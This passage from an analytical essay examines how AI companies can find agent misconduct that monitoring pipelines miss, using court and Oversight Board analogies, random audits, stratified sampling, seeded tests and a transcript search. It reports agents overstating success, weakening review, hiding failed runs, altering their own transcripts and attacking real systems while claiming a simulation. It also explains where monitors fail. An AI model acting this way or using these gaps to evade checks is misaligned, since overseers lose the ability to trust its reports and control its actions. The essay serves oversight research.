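| Granted, without a brief | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| Granted, with a brief | 30% | 38% |

Overall, the Court granted paid petitions about 28 times as often as fee-waived ones. Among petitions with an outside brief, it granted fee-waived ones at least as often as paid ones, but only 78 fee-waived petitions had such a brief. Groups presumably chose those 78 because they were exceptionally strong, so the table does not show that briefs would help the other 72,000. Feldman points out that many fee-waived petitions are frivolous or depend heavily on their particular facts. Still, outside groups supported one paid petition in 13 and one fee-waived petition in about 920. If there are other good cases among the fee-waived petitions, very few people with the means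 to help are looking for them.

In the 1982 Term, the Court put only a handful of fee-waived petitions on the discuss list. Any justice could have added more, but only petitions they knew about. The ways around the clerks' screening therefore probably help least where that screening is hardest to check.

### Counterparts in an AI company

Each of these routes has a rough equivalent in a pipeline that triages AI transcripts.

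| At the Court | In an AI company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any justice adds a petition to the discuss list | Any reviewer can open any transcript | The reviewer needs a reason to choose it |
| Four of nine justices accept a case | A minority of reviewers can start a full investigation | A small team may think alike |
| One justice has a petition held over | One reviewer can demand a second look before a case closes | It may go mostly to cases already under suspicion |
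| A justice dissents from a denial | An overruled reviewer files an objection that people outside the team can read | It comes after the decision |
| The Solicitor General files a petition | A security team with a good record gets its reports read automatically | It reports what concerns that team |
| Outside groups file briefs | Employees, users and other companies report incidents | Somebody has to notice the harm |

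No one has measured these equivalents as political scientists have measured the Court's, but some of the incidents described earlier show why they matter. Deleted jobs exposed Anthropic's unlogged agents, and OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search of old evaluation runs. Both pieces of information came from outside the monitoring pipeline. People at OpenAI had noticed the agents' message board, but the company lacked a reliable way to pass on what they knew, so the leaders in charge of incident response did not hear about it for more than a month.

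Reports from people should therefore go straight to a human reviewer, because the second-stage filter that handles the monitor's flags may discard them for the same reason it discarded the original transcript. The person who made the report should also get an answer, since an employee who hears nothing will probably stop reporting. A petitioner at least learns that the Court said no and can try again with a better case.

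Reviewers who are allowed to open any transcript also need a way to find the ones they want. Before each conference, every justice's chambers gets a list of all the petitions awaiting a decision, but nobody could read a list of 50 million transcripts. Reviewers therefore need a search tool that finds transcripts by agent, project, time or the files an agent changed. A reviewer who hears that somebody's results look odd could then find the relevant sessions the same day.

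Users can check some flags better than the company's own staff, because they know what they asked for. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, describes a system that can stop a customer's agent when its actions may not match its instructions. OpenAI asks developers to show the error to the person responsible for the task, who should compare the agent's actions with the intended work. The alerts give at most a category of concern, without a transcript, so customers need their own records to make this comparison. Customers also have no general way to resume a stopped conversation, even if they conclude that the monitor was wrong.

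This check corrects false alarms and can confirm real problems, but only in sessions that the monitor has flagged. A customer gets no alert about a session that the monitor wrongly passed, and the system does not cover requests through Chat Completions, an older interface. To learn about misses, a company needs a separate way for users to report an agent that nothing stopped.

Reporting requirements can also limit access to reviewers. If a form asks for session numbers, logs and a detailed explanation, the reports will be more reliable, but a contractor with ten minutes to spare won't send one. A large customer with a contact at the company will get a hearing more easily than someone with a free account. A company could accept a two-sentence report and have an employee find the transcript and fill in the rest, helping the reporter as a good lawyer helps a petitioner. It could also set aside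 a few places each week for reports from people who have never had one accepted, so that reporters with a good record don't take up all the reviewers' time.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is a bypass that attracts far more cases than anyone can consider. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set it up to review the company's decisions about users' posts, and it began accepting cases in October 2020. Users who have lost an appeal to Meta can turn to the Board, whose rulings on individual posts bind the company. Meta can also refer cases. By the end of 2021, users had submitted more than a million appeals and the Board had issued 20 decisions, fewer than one for every 50,000 appeals.

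So many people use this bypass that it needs its own filter. The Board's staff narrow down the appeals, and a committee of members chooses from a shortlist, looking for difficult cases that affect many people or raise questions about Meta's policies. Like the Supreme Court's Rule 10, this approach prioritizes important cases over correcting ordinary mistakes, so a user whose harmless post Meta removed by accident has little chance of a ruling.

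The few cases that got through included many errors. By the Board's account, Meta decided on a second look that it had been wrong in roughly 40% of the cases shortlisted in that first period. This is not Meta's overall error rate, because the committee was looking for doubtful cases. But Meta's ordinary review had produced those mistakes, and the company often recognized them once the Board took an interest in a case. Meta also promised to apply the Board's rulings to identical posts in a similar context where it could. An AI company could likewise search for similar transcripts whenever a report proves correct.

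At first, only users whose posts Meta had removed could appeal, so the Board heard about wrongful removals but not about harmful posts that Meta had missed. In April 2021, it began accepting appeals from people who had reported a post that Meta then left up. An AI company has the same gap if it lets users contest a stopped session but gives them no way to report one that should have been stopped.

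Access to the Board was also uneven. Most early appeals came from the United States, Canada and Europe, although most of Facebook's users live elsewhere, and the Board did not believe this reflected where the problems were. To appeal, a person has to know the Board exists and expect a complaint to be worth the trouble.

### Harm that nobody can report

Everyone who petitions the Supreme Court knows that they lost in a lower court, and everyone who appeals to the Oversight Board has seen the post they are appealing about. But for some harm caused by AI agents, nobody starts out knowing that there is anything to report. Someone first has to notice that something went wrong, connect it with an agent, and know whom to tell.

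Suppose a researcher at an AI company asks an agent to compare two ways of training a model. The agent leaves out eight failed runs of one method, which makes that method look better. The researcher sees nothing to complain about, so the company adopts the worse method and its next model is slightly less capable than it could be. If the agent had been comparing two safety measures instead, the company might release a model that is less safe than it believes. A monitor could easily mistake the missing runs for ordinary data cleaning, and no reviewer would think to open the transcript.

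Reports can therefore be badly misleading about what agents do wrong. Suppose agents cause ten visible failures a month, such as deleted files, and 100 quiet errors in research. Employees notice 80% of the failures but only 2% of the quiet errors, and they report half of what they notice. The company will receive four reports of visible failures and one of a quiet error. Anyone who relied on the reports would conclude that visible failures are four times as common as quiet errors, when they are a tenth as common.

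Changes in the number of reports are just as hard to interpret. Fee-waived filings at the Court have fallen by nearly 65% since the 2006 Term, according to The Dallas Express' *Path to Supreme Court Narrows as Petitions Drop 56% Since 2006*. The decline is unexplained, and it does not prove that poor litigants now have fewer good cases. If employees' reports about agents fell by as much, the company could not tell whether the agents had improved, the employees had given up, or the remaining errors had become harder to see.

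## Auditing what was never escalated

People report only the harm they notice. A company that wants to know what else its pipeline misses has to examine transcripts that no monitor flagged and no person reported. This work is dull because nearly all of those transcripts are harmless.

### Verification bias

If a hospital performs biopsies only on patients with abnormal scans, it can't tell how many cancers the scans missed. Every cancer it confirms will have shown up on a scan, so the scans will seem to have a recall of 100%. Statisticians call this verification bias. An AI company has the same problem if its reviewers check only the transcripts its monitor flags. They can measure the monitor's precision but not its recall.

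A company can partly avoid the bias by using cases it learned of in some other way. In March 2026, OpenAI compared its monitor's flags with employees' own reports of bad behavior by agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) says the monitor had flagged everything the employees reported, although OpenAI could not confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real traffic. GovAI objects that the comparison means little if employees notice only obvious misbehavior.

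In an invented example, agents misbehave 1,000 times, blatantly in 100 cases and subtly in 900. The monitor flags all the blatant cases and 10% of the subtle ones, and employees report 20 of the blatant cases. The monitor's recall is 100% on the reported cases but 19% across all 1,000. Collecting more reports would not correct the estimate as long as employees keep noticing only blatant cases.

OpenAI's result is still useful, because a monitor that missed things employees could see would have a serious flaw. By October, OpenAI was also testing its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and auditing current internal traffic.

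### A random audit of unflagged transcripts

Suppose agents produce a million transcripts. The monitor flags 1,000, and reviewers read all of them and confirm that 80 are concerning. The company then has people read a random sample of 5,000 of the 999,000 unflagged transcripts, and they find two more concerning ones.

Two in 5,000 is 0.04%, and 0.04% of 999,000 is about 400 missed transcripts. The pipeline has therefore caught about 80 of 480 concerning transcripts, a recall of 17%. Without the audit, the company would have known only of the 80 or so that were flagged.

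An estimate based on two finds is very rough, because another sample of the same size could easily contain none or five. The usual 95% interval runs from about 48 missed transcripts to about 1,440, which puts recall between 5% and 62%. Even so, a company that had assumed 95% recall would learn that its figure was far too high.

| Unflagged transcripts read | Concerning ones found | Best estimate of the number missed | Plausible recall |
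|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | At least 12% |
| 5,000 | 2 | 400 | 5% to 62% |
| 50,000 | 20 | 400 | 11% to 25% |

The top row of the table uses the "rule of three." If a random sample of *n* items contains no bad ones, the true share of bad items could still be as high as about 3/*n*. If a share *p* of all items is bad, the chance of finding none in *n* draws is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so a sample with no bad items would be surprising if the share were higher.

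A company that reads 300 unflagged transcripts and finds nothing wrong can therefore rule out a rate much above 1%, but not 1% itself. In a week with 50 million transcripts, a 1% rate would mean 500,000 bad ones. The rule also applies to tests of a monitor. In the larger batch from the ordering-agent study, the automatic gate caught none of 23 confirmed defects, and Zhang and colleagues calculate that its true recall could still be as high as 13%.

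Audits take a lot of work when incidents are rare. In the example, an audit that found no incidents would have to cover about 37,000 unflagged transcripts to show that recall is at least 50%, and about 337,000 to show at least 90%. At half an hour each, even the original 5,000 would take one person more than a year. A company could have a slower, more capable AI model read the sample and have people check only what it finds, but the audit would then miss whatever that model misses.

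Human auditors miss things too. The two people who labeled 80 of the ordering agent's conversations disagreed about eight. Zhang and colleagues concluded that in seven of those eight, one person had missed a real defect. If the auditors in the example recognize only half of the concerning transcripts they read, the pipeline has missed about 800 such transcripts instead of 400, and its recall is 9%. Having two people independently read the same part of the sample gives a rough estimate of this error.

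The sample must also come from a complete list of transcripts. If the company samples only transcripts its monitor read, the result applies only to those, and the unread ones could contain any number of incidents. The audit should therefore treat transcripts that a monitor read and passed and logged transcripts that no monitor read as separate groups.

### Sampling some groups more heavily

Misconduct is unlikely to be spread evenly over a company's traffic. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used AI judges to search about 8,600 stored sessions of real coding work for agents that overstated their success or weakened the review of their work without permission. The sessions came from a public dataset called SWE-chat and from Transluce, the research organization that ran the study.

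| Severe behavior | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening monitoring or review | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overstating success | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Averaging the two collections would give a rate of about 1% for each behavior, which describes neither collection. The true rates may be higher, because Zhang tuned the judges mainly to avoid false positives in severe cases. The collections differed in many ways, including which models people used, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

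Auditors can use such differences through stratified sampling, dividing the transcripts into groups and sampling each group separately. Suppose 50,000 of the 999,000 unflagged transcripts come from agents with unusual setups or access to sensitive systems, and these contain 320 of the 400 missed incidents. The auditors can still read only 5,000 transcripts.

| Group | Unflagged | Missed incidents | Expected finds, plain random sample | Expected finds, 2,500 from each group |
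|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual setup or sensitive access | 50,000 | 320 | 1.6 | 16 |
| Everything else | 949,000 | 80 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

For the same amount of reading, the auditors can expect to find about 16 incidents instead of two. Sixteen is enough to estimate the rate in the first group fairly well and to see what the monitor is getting wrong. The estimate of the total improves less, with its typical error falling from about 280 to 190. Finding one incident in the large group would still add 380 to that estimate, because each transcript they read there represents 380.

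The auditors have to scale up each group's finds separately. If they apply the rate of 16 finds in 5,000 to all 999,000 transcripts, they will estimate more than 3,000 missed incidents, eight times too many. They also shouldn't drop the large group to save time, because the belief that it is safe may be the most important one to test.

The groups have to be based on something the company knows before anyone reads the transcripts, such as the platform, the agent's permissions, or a suspicion score just below the threshold. OpenAI has also tried using AI judges to find stored ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, drawing only on users whose settings allow this use. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain problems. The signal is helpful but fairly weak, because most problems could still be in the far larger number of conversations where the user's mood didn't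 get worse. It can also miss deception, since a user who has been deceived may have no reason to be upset.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If a company already knows its monitor's error rates, it can estimate how common misconduct is from the flags alone. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests. Flags come from bad transcripts that the monitor catches and harmless ones that it wrongly marks:

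Flagged share = recall × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

True share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a monitor with 50% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 5.9% of transcripts. The true share of transcripts with misconduct is then (5.9 − 1) / (50 − 1), or 10%. The raw flag rate is only about three-fifths of that.

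The correction depends on an estimate of recall, and if verification bias distorts that estimate, it will distort the result too. In the example with a million transcripts, a company that believed its recall was 100% would calculate that there were 80 concerning transcripts, the number it already knew about. With the audit's 17%, the formula gives about 480. The correction therefore can't replace an audit, but it lets a company use one audit's recall figure to interpret flags for some time afterward, as long as neither the monitor nor the agents change much.

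The recall figure must also count the same things as the flags. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the correction with a gate that flags 10% of conversations and catches about 20% of defects, which would mean that between 29% and 56% of conversations are defective, depending on the false-alarm rate. They warn that this is only a rough order of magnitude, because their 20% is the share of recurring problems the gate caught, while the formula needs the share of defective conversations it caught.

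The method fails completely if the monitor flags nothing. The flagged share is zero, so the formula returns zero or a negative number for any assumed positive recall. The monitor's actual recall and false positive rate are also zero, and entering those gives 0/0, which is undefined. The ordering agent's gate was in this position, so only people who read the conversations could estimate how many were defective.

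### Seeded tests

Auditors might have to read thousands of real transcripts to find one incident, so planting test incidents takes much less work. Pistillo and colleagues point out that US regulators already require this in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds and measures how often the screeners spot them. Medical laboratories must process test samples alongside real patients' samples or face sanctions. The results of the test samples are already known, but the laboratory isn't told them.

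Anthropic and OpenAI test their monitors by planting transcripts of harmful actions, which GovAI calls "synthetic attacks." Apollo Research has also tested automated reviewers at both companies by inserting failures of varying severity into transcripts from real agents. These tests all evaluate software. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

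How much of the pipeline a test covers depends on where the planted item enters. Engineers who hand a transcript directly to the monitor learn whether the monitor flags it, but not whether the company would have logged it, the filter would have discarded it, or a reviewer would have dismissed it. A fuller test has an agent perform the planted action, such as adding a hidden weakness to a harmless program, on the platform where employees normally work. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, a single planted request for help with a weapon would have gone unblocked and unflagged, revealing the fault in a day instead of eleven months.

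The number of planted items limits what a company can conclude, just as sample size does in an audit. A pipeline that catches all 30 planted items may still miss up to about 10% of similar ones. If it catches all 300 in a larger test, that figure falls to about 1%, but only for the kinds of incident that the items represent.

Pistillo and colleagues warn that seeded tests probably overstate how much a pipeline catches, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. A reviewer who knows two items a week are fake may also start looking for signs of fakery instead of misconduct. Fake items are often too neat, with one obvious bad act in a short session, while in a real case the act may be one of several hundred steps and come with a plausible excuse.

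Real incidents make better test items for this reason. Anthropic ran new offline monitors on the transcripts in which Claude models had attacked real systems from a test environment. The monitors missed the case Anthropic considered most worrying, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository and 15 real systems installed it. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. An engineer inventing a test might well have left out such statements.

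Someone also has to think of a kind of misconduct before planting it. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a hacking exercise that showed signs of both a real and a simulated environment and could not be solved within the permitted systems. The company added one only after the incidents. A seeded test based on the same assumptions as the monitor's instructions will have the same gaps.

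### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

A company can also go back through its stored transcripts once it knows what to look for. Anthropic began its first search for cyber incidents on July 23, 2026, and had identified three by the next day. To save time, it had an AI agent search the roughly 141,000 transcripts, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access.

In August, while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic noticed the runs that its own review had overlooked and found a fourth incident among them, from January. By Anthropic's account, this incident was the reason for the much larger search that followed, though some news coverage says that search discovered it.

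The larger search covered about 481 million transcripts, including hacking tests, many other evaluations, training environments and the logs of agents that other agents had started. Anthropic first scanned them all for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then looked more closely at each of the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that had such signs. At half an hour per transcript, people would have needed about 2,300 working years to do the same. Claude's review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

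This is good evidence that incidents like these four were rare. But the search was also a triage pipeline, with a monitor and a filter, and no one has published its recall. If an agent had sabotaged research or tampered with another model's training without using the internet, the transcript would not have met the first stage's selection criteria. Finding all four known incidents is a weak test of recall, because a search that caught only half of such cases would still have a 6% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it designed the search, so they could have influenced what it looked for.

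Auditors can also find the right transcript and misjudge it. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later reran parts of the sessions, altering the evidence about whether the environment was real. Mythos 5 kept attacking even with stronger evidence of a real environment, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now considers the behavior misaligned and regrets relying so heavily on what the model said it believed.

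One of these experiments suggests a way to make audits more reliable. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the output of single commands without the rest of the session, they were much more likely to recognize that the system was real than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. A human or AI auditor could look at an agent's commands and their results before reading its explanations. Nobody has reported testing this as an audit method, and it would make some harmless actions look suspicious.

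| Method | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | How many incidents the pipeline misses, including unexpected kinds | Very rare incidents, or misconduct that the auditors don't recognize |
| Seeded test | Recall for known kinds at each stage, and how fast people respond | How common real misconduct is, or kinds that nobody thought to plant |
| Later search of stored transcripts | Individual rare incidents among millions of transcripts | Incidents without the signs it looks for, or without a stored transcript |

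The methods work best together. Suppose a random audit finds that an agent copied a password into a shared file, a behavior no monitor was designed to detect. The company can search its stored transcripts for other copied passwords and then turn the clearest examples into seeded tests. Without the audit, it would have had no reason to search or test for this behavior.

### What companies could report

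Outsiders need some of these results to judge a company's monitoring for themselves. GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report what share of their models' output monitors read, for each type of deployment;
2. report what share of synthetic attacks the pipeline sends to human review;
3. report what share of those the reviewers then escalate;
4. report how much time passes between an attack and its detection;
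5. make the synthetic attacks similar to what a real attack might look like.

Multiplying the first three figures gives a rough end-to-end recall for such attacks, if they are spread evenly over the traffic. GovAI notes that Anthropic had reported how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often the attacks pass the later filters and reach a person. Anthropic's August risk report did include results for its filter, so the largest remaining gap in the reporting is human review.

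None of the five recommendations includes a random audit of real, unflagged transcripts. A company could follow them all without knowing how many real incidents it was missing or whether they resembled its synthetic attacks. Adding a line to the report such as "5,000 unflagged transcripts read, two concerning" would partly fix this.

Pistillo and colleagues propose two measures of human review for government use. The first is the share of flaws missed in their proposed end-to-end test. The second is the time to "review and patch," which runs from the agent's action to the flag, then to a person's review, and then to a fix. They cite an OpenAI incident in which the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. GovAI's fourth figure would record only the time from the action to the flag.

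Anthropic reports that its reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days early in a model's deployment. But such figures have their own verification bias, because a transcript that nobody reviews has no review time. The January incident was discovered in August, so no average calculated before then could have included its delay of about seven months. Companies can avoid this problem by reporting the share of planted flaws that people handle within an hour, a day and a week, and counting any they never find as failures.

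monika_j and Hobbhahn want evaluators to test a broader set of six claims. The first two, on coverage and detection, match what GovAI wants measured. The third is that the monitors can be trusted. A seeded test can't establish this, because a monitor protecting a rogue agent could still flag every planted item it recognized as a test. The proposal also covers whether the company would properly disclose an incident, but not sandboxes or other ways of limiting the damage.

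A company's own figures are also hard to check from outside. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's and publish detailed reports at least quarterly, covering agent monitoring among other areas. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a first attempt in November, in which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to tell whether a clean result came from a thorough search or from restricted access. METR's agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

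Evaluators are still at an early stage of developing shared methods for reading transcripts. CAISI, the US government's AI standards center, describes in its blog post *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* how it used AI tools to find agents that cheated in its evaluations. The post calls for evaluators to develop shared practices. Until they do, two companies could report the same miss rate after very different audits.

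### Keeping records of what was turned down

Outsiders can study the Supreme Court's screening only because Justice Blackmun kept his pool memos, including those on petitions the Court refused. The studies by Stras and by Blake and colleagues depended on those memos. Justice Powell destroyed his records of refused cases, so Palmer could not learn from Powell's papers how often a clerk's advice to deny had decided the outcome.

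An AI company that stores only flagged transcripts will have records like Powell's. Its staff can use them to calculate the monitor's precision but not its recall. They also can't test a new monitor on what the old one missed, or search for a kind of misconduct that nobody knew about when the agents were running.

Keeping everything may be too expensive, and it conflicts with the privacy of customers who want their data deleted. A random sample needs far less space. Sampling one in every thousand of 50 million weekly transcripts gives 50,000, which is ample for the audits described above but would almost certainly miss any particular rare incident. If the company must delete customer data after 30 days, auditors could read their sample before then and keep only the counts. Internal evaluations rarely raise the same privacy concerns, and deleting their transcripts after 30 days would have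 erased the record of the January incident long before anyone looked for it.

The record should include the original transcript as well as the monitor's score and summary, the version of the monitor's instructions, and any reviewer's verdict. Like a pool memo, a stored summary can't show what its writer left out. The records also need protection from the agents they describe, since the agents in the Hugging Face attack altered some of their own transcripts. Much of this risk would be dealt with by a copy that agents can't write to and that outside evaluators can sample without the monitoring team choosing for them.
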